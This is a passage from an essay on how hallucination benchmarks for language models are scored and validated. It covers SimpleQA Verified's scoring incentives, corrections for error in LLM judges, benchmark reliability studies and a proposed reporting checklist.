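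Models may also have seen the public questions and answers during training. Epoch AI suspects this of one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct. This step still lacks a fresh set of questions, written and filtered by the same procedure and kept private.

### From similar questions to hallucination

SimpleQA Verified could measure how many facts a model can recall without tools, or how readily it states falsehoods. Haas and colleagues mostly claim the first, and there is decent evidence for it. In announcing its FACTS benchmarks, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the share of questions not answered correctly fell by 39%. Errors on the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* fell by 35%. These similar drops are convergent evidence, but they come from one pair of models and two tests made by the same company.

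Wei and colleagues also asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct, as we would expect if the test reflects what models have retained.

The evidence is much weaker for a tendency to state falsehoods. These are some of the 2025 results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
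| DeepSeek R1 | 32.7% | 63.7% | 3.6% | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |

The score is the harmonic mean that Wei and colleagues chose for SimpleQA. If $c$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $a$ the share attempted, it simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2c}{1+a}.$$

An extra guess with probability $q$ of being right adds an average of $2q$ to the numerator of $F$ and 1 to the denominator, so guessing raises the expected score whenever $q>F/2$. This threshold is 28% for Gemini and 14% for Opus, so a model can improve its score with answers that are mostly false.

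The grader also checks only the direct answer. One accepted reply gives the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour as 103 km (the reference is 105 km) and adds, unchecked, that the organisers shortened the course because of extreme heat. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short factual answers predicts accuracy in long ones. Epoch's new prompt shows that one instruction can nearly eliminate declining to answer, so a claim about a model's general tendency would need results from several prompts.

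### From hallucination to a decision

To choose a model, the library has to decide how bad a false answer is. With a penalty of $p$ points for each wrong answer, as in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, Gemini would earn $55.3-43.6p$ points per 100 questions and Opus $19.2-16.3p$. Opus does better only if $p$ is above about 1.32, but both totals are then negative, so the library would do better with no chatbot, which would score zero. Opus is therefore never the best choice on these questions, even though it makes far fewer false statements.

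This calculation is still not enough to decide which model the library should buy. Visitors would ask easier questions, and the library would presumably turn on web search, which these results exclude. A librarian could get the missing evidence by collecting 200 real questions from visitors, running both models on them with search, and checking the answers.

These scores probably support, at most, a claim like "Without search tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro recalls more obscure facts of this kind than DeepSeek R1." The 23-point gap is far larger than the sampling error. Both models attempted nearly every question, so a difference in caution can't explain the gap. The questions were selected with the help of an older Gemini model, which should, if anything, have put Gemini 2.5 Pro at a disadvantage. Grading errors could explain the gap only if they differed enormously between the two models.

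Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4 but gave 2.7 times as many wrong answers, so the scores don't support the claim that Gemini hallucinates less.

### Correcting a rate for label error

The formula given earlier for correcting a score when the labelling errors are known can also be written in the terms that doctors use for diagnostic tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly hallucinated answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it accepts. Then

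$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this version and credits Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

The counts from Valjakka and colleagues show both how it works and how it fails. With the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 133 of the 134 Llama answers that the human annotator considered hallucinated, and accepted 56 of the 166 that the annotator accepted. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.993 and its specificity 0.337. It flagged 81% of the answers overall, so the corrected rate is

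$$\frac{0.81+0.337-1}{0.993+0.337-1}\approx 0.447.$$

This matches the human rate of 44.7%, but only because the same answers supplied the correction. A fairer test is to apply Llama's correction to the other two models:

| Answers from | GPT-5.4's rate | Rate after Llama's correction | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81.0% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.3% | 39.6% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.0% | 99.2% | 51.0% |

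GPT-5.4 accepted 34% of Llama's acceptable answers and 32% of Gemma's, but only 2% of Mistral's (3 of 147). An error rate measured on Llama's answers therefore works well for Gemma's and fails completely for Mistral's. Discovering this required human labels for Mistral's answers, so label error has to be measured separately for each kind of output.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term "judge-invariance assumption" for the idea that a judge makes the same errors on every model's output. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two criticisms of a scientific paper are alike. It measures the judge's errors on 164 pairs of criticisms, applies a correction based on those errors to 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption as a limitation. GPT-5.4's specificity on this task was 0.968,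 so it does not always perform as poorly as it did on Llama's answers.

Measuring the judge's errors on Mistral's own answers gives the right rate, but the result is very unstable because the denominator of the correction is only 0.02. If GPT-5.4 had flagged one more answer out of 300, the corrected rate would have risen from 51% to 67%. With the factual-correctness instructions, the denominator is 0.78 for Llama's answers, and one extra flag changes the result by less than half a percentage point. Fixing the judge's instructions first and then correcting the remaining error is therefore much better.

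If every model needs its own human labels, correcting the judge's rate may not be the best use of them. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are false and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. People label a random 200 answers, and the judge labels those and another 1,000. The human labels alone estimate the rate of false answers with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Using them only to correct the judge's rate raises the standard error to about 3.2 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method called PPI++, which has a standard error of about 2.1 points here. It starts with the human rate on the 200 answers and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the other 1,000 answers and on those 200.

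All of these methods estimate the rate that the human annotators would have reported, which may differ from the true rate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates errors that come from difficult items, from an annotator's lasting habits, and from temporary lapses such as tiredness. Having an annotator repeat the work can reveal lapses, and adding a second annotator can reveal habits, but neither helps with an item that misleads everyone. These methods can't fix a bad annotation guide either. The two Velmora annotators agreed perfectly that 70% of answers were hallucinated when only 30% contained a falsehood, and the methods would still return 70%.

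### An early attempt to test the tests

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, tried to measure the quality of hallucination benchmarks themselves. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and counted a response as hallucinated if it was inconsistent with the image. They ran six benchmark tasks on 20 versions of nine models and calculated four figures for each task:

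- **Test-retest reliability** is the correlation between the models' scores on two runs with different random seeds.
- **Parallel-forms reliability** is the correlation between their scores on the original prompts and on reworded ones. For yes-or-no questions, the rewording reverses the correct answer.
- **Content validity** is the share of sampled questions that have a correct reference answer and test the intended type of hallucination.
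- **Criterion validity** is the correlation between the automatic scores and the scores that people give the same responses.

The table below shows the results of the first, second and fourth of these for some of the benchmarks. The last row is HQH, Yan and colleagues' own benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Retest | Reworded | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes-or-no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
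| OpenCHAIR | image descriptions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| GAVIE | open questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | open questions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Content validity for the existing benchmarks ranged from 74% to 90%, so even the best had faults in about a tenth of the sampled questions.

POPE's scores were almost perfectly repeatable and agreed closely with human scores, yet they changed greatly when Yan and colleagues reversed the questions. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy, for example, fell from 79% to 50%. The model answered "yes" to only 2% of the reversed questions, so its score reflected a tendency to answer "no" as well as its ability to recognize what was in the images.

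The human scores didn't reveal this because people judged the same responses to the same prompts as the program. If a model says "no" out of habit and the object is absent, a person and a program will both mark the answer correct. Their agreement is evidence that the program scores answers correctly, but not that the score measures hallucination.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the rates are right. GPT-5.4's faithfulness rates for Llama, Gemma and Mistral correlate at about 0.90 with the human rates but are 36 to 48 points too high. Three models are too few to estimate the correlation reliably, but the example shows that this kind of criterion validity covers the order of models and the relative gaps between them, not how high the rates are.

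HQH did well on the three figures in the table, though its makers also designed the framework. Its judge first decides whether the main answer is right, then separately counts any added claims that contradict the image. Text benchmarks would benefit from a similar separate count. SimpleQA Verified, for example, could use one to report invented details about a bicycle race.

### What a benchmark paper should report

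Valjakka and colleagues recommend that papers state whether their labels target faithfulness or factual correctness, tell judges that absence from the reference isn't contradiction, and check the labels against a small human-labelled set. The failures described so far suggest a slightly longer list:

| What to report | The failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Whether a hallucination is an unsupported claim or a false one, and how the rule treats doubt | True additions counted as hallucinations, as in GPT-5.4's labels |
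| How the designers chose the questions, and which models they used to filter them | A comparison biased against those models, or a rate on hard questions mistaken for an everyday one |
| The error rate of the reference answers, measured on the final set | Faults that filtering has concentrated or that came from an older benchmark |
| The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model's answers | A correction that works for Gemma and fails for Mistral |
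| The exact prompt, and the counts of right, wrong and declined answers | A high score that hides more false answers, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 |
| Results from reruns and reworded prompts, with the number of questions | A stable score that reflects a habit of saying "no" |
| The strongest claim the designers make, and any evidence from the setting it concerns | A test of recall without search used to choose a chatbot with search |

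Errors inherited from older benchmarks are common enough to deserve a separate check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from older mathematics and knowledge tests in newer benchmarks, sometimes copied into many generated variants. The mistakes carried over because designers had assumed the old labels were correct.

### Is this too expensive?

A benchmark designer could object that this much validation is impractical for a test that will be out of date within months. The objection has some merit. Less than a year after Haas and colleagues published SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI had changed the prompt and retired its old scores. Evidence about a judge's errors can go out of date even faster, because each new model may write answers that the judge misgrades in a new way.

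Much of the work of validating a score doesn't have to be repeated. A designer can reuse the annotation guide, the checked reference answers and a set of deliberately edited answers to test every new judge. Most of the reporting takes almost no effort, since the designers already have the prompt, the counts and the list of models used for filtering. The main recurring task is having people label answers from each new model. If checking an answer takes three minutes, 200 answers take ten hours, which is a small part of the work of developing a model or equipping a hospital with one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for deciding which kinds of answers to label to get a narrower margin of error from the same effort.

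The amount of validation should also depend on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured, and that no single checklist can settle validity. An engineer deciding which of two versions to inspect can reasonably skip most of the list, but a regulator can't. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and the classification determines which obligations a developer has.

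The objection is strongest for evidence that a score predicts errors in ordinary use, because some of that evidence can come only after a model is released, when a newer model may already be on the way. Developers can't avoid this delay by spending more. They can still publish the score at launch as a result on a particular set of questions, then add a claim about ordinary use if later evidence supports it.
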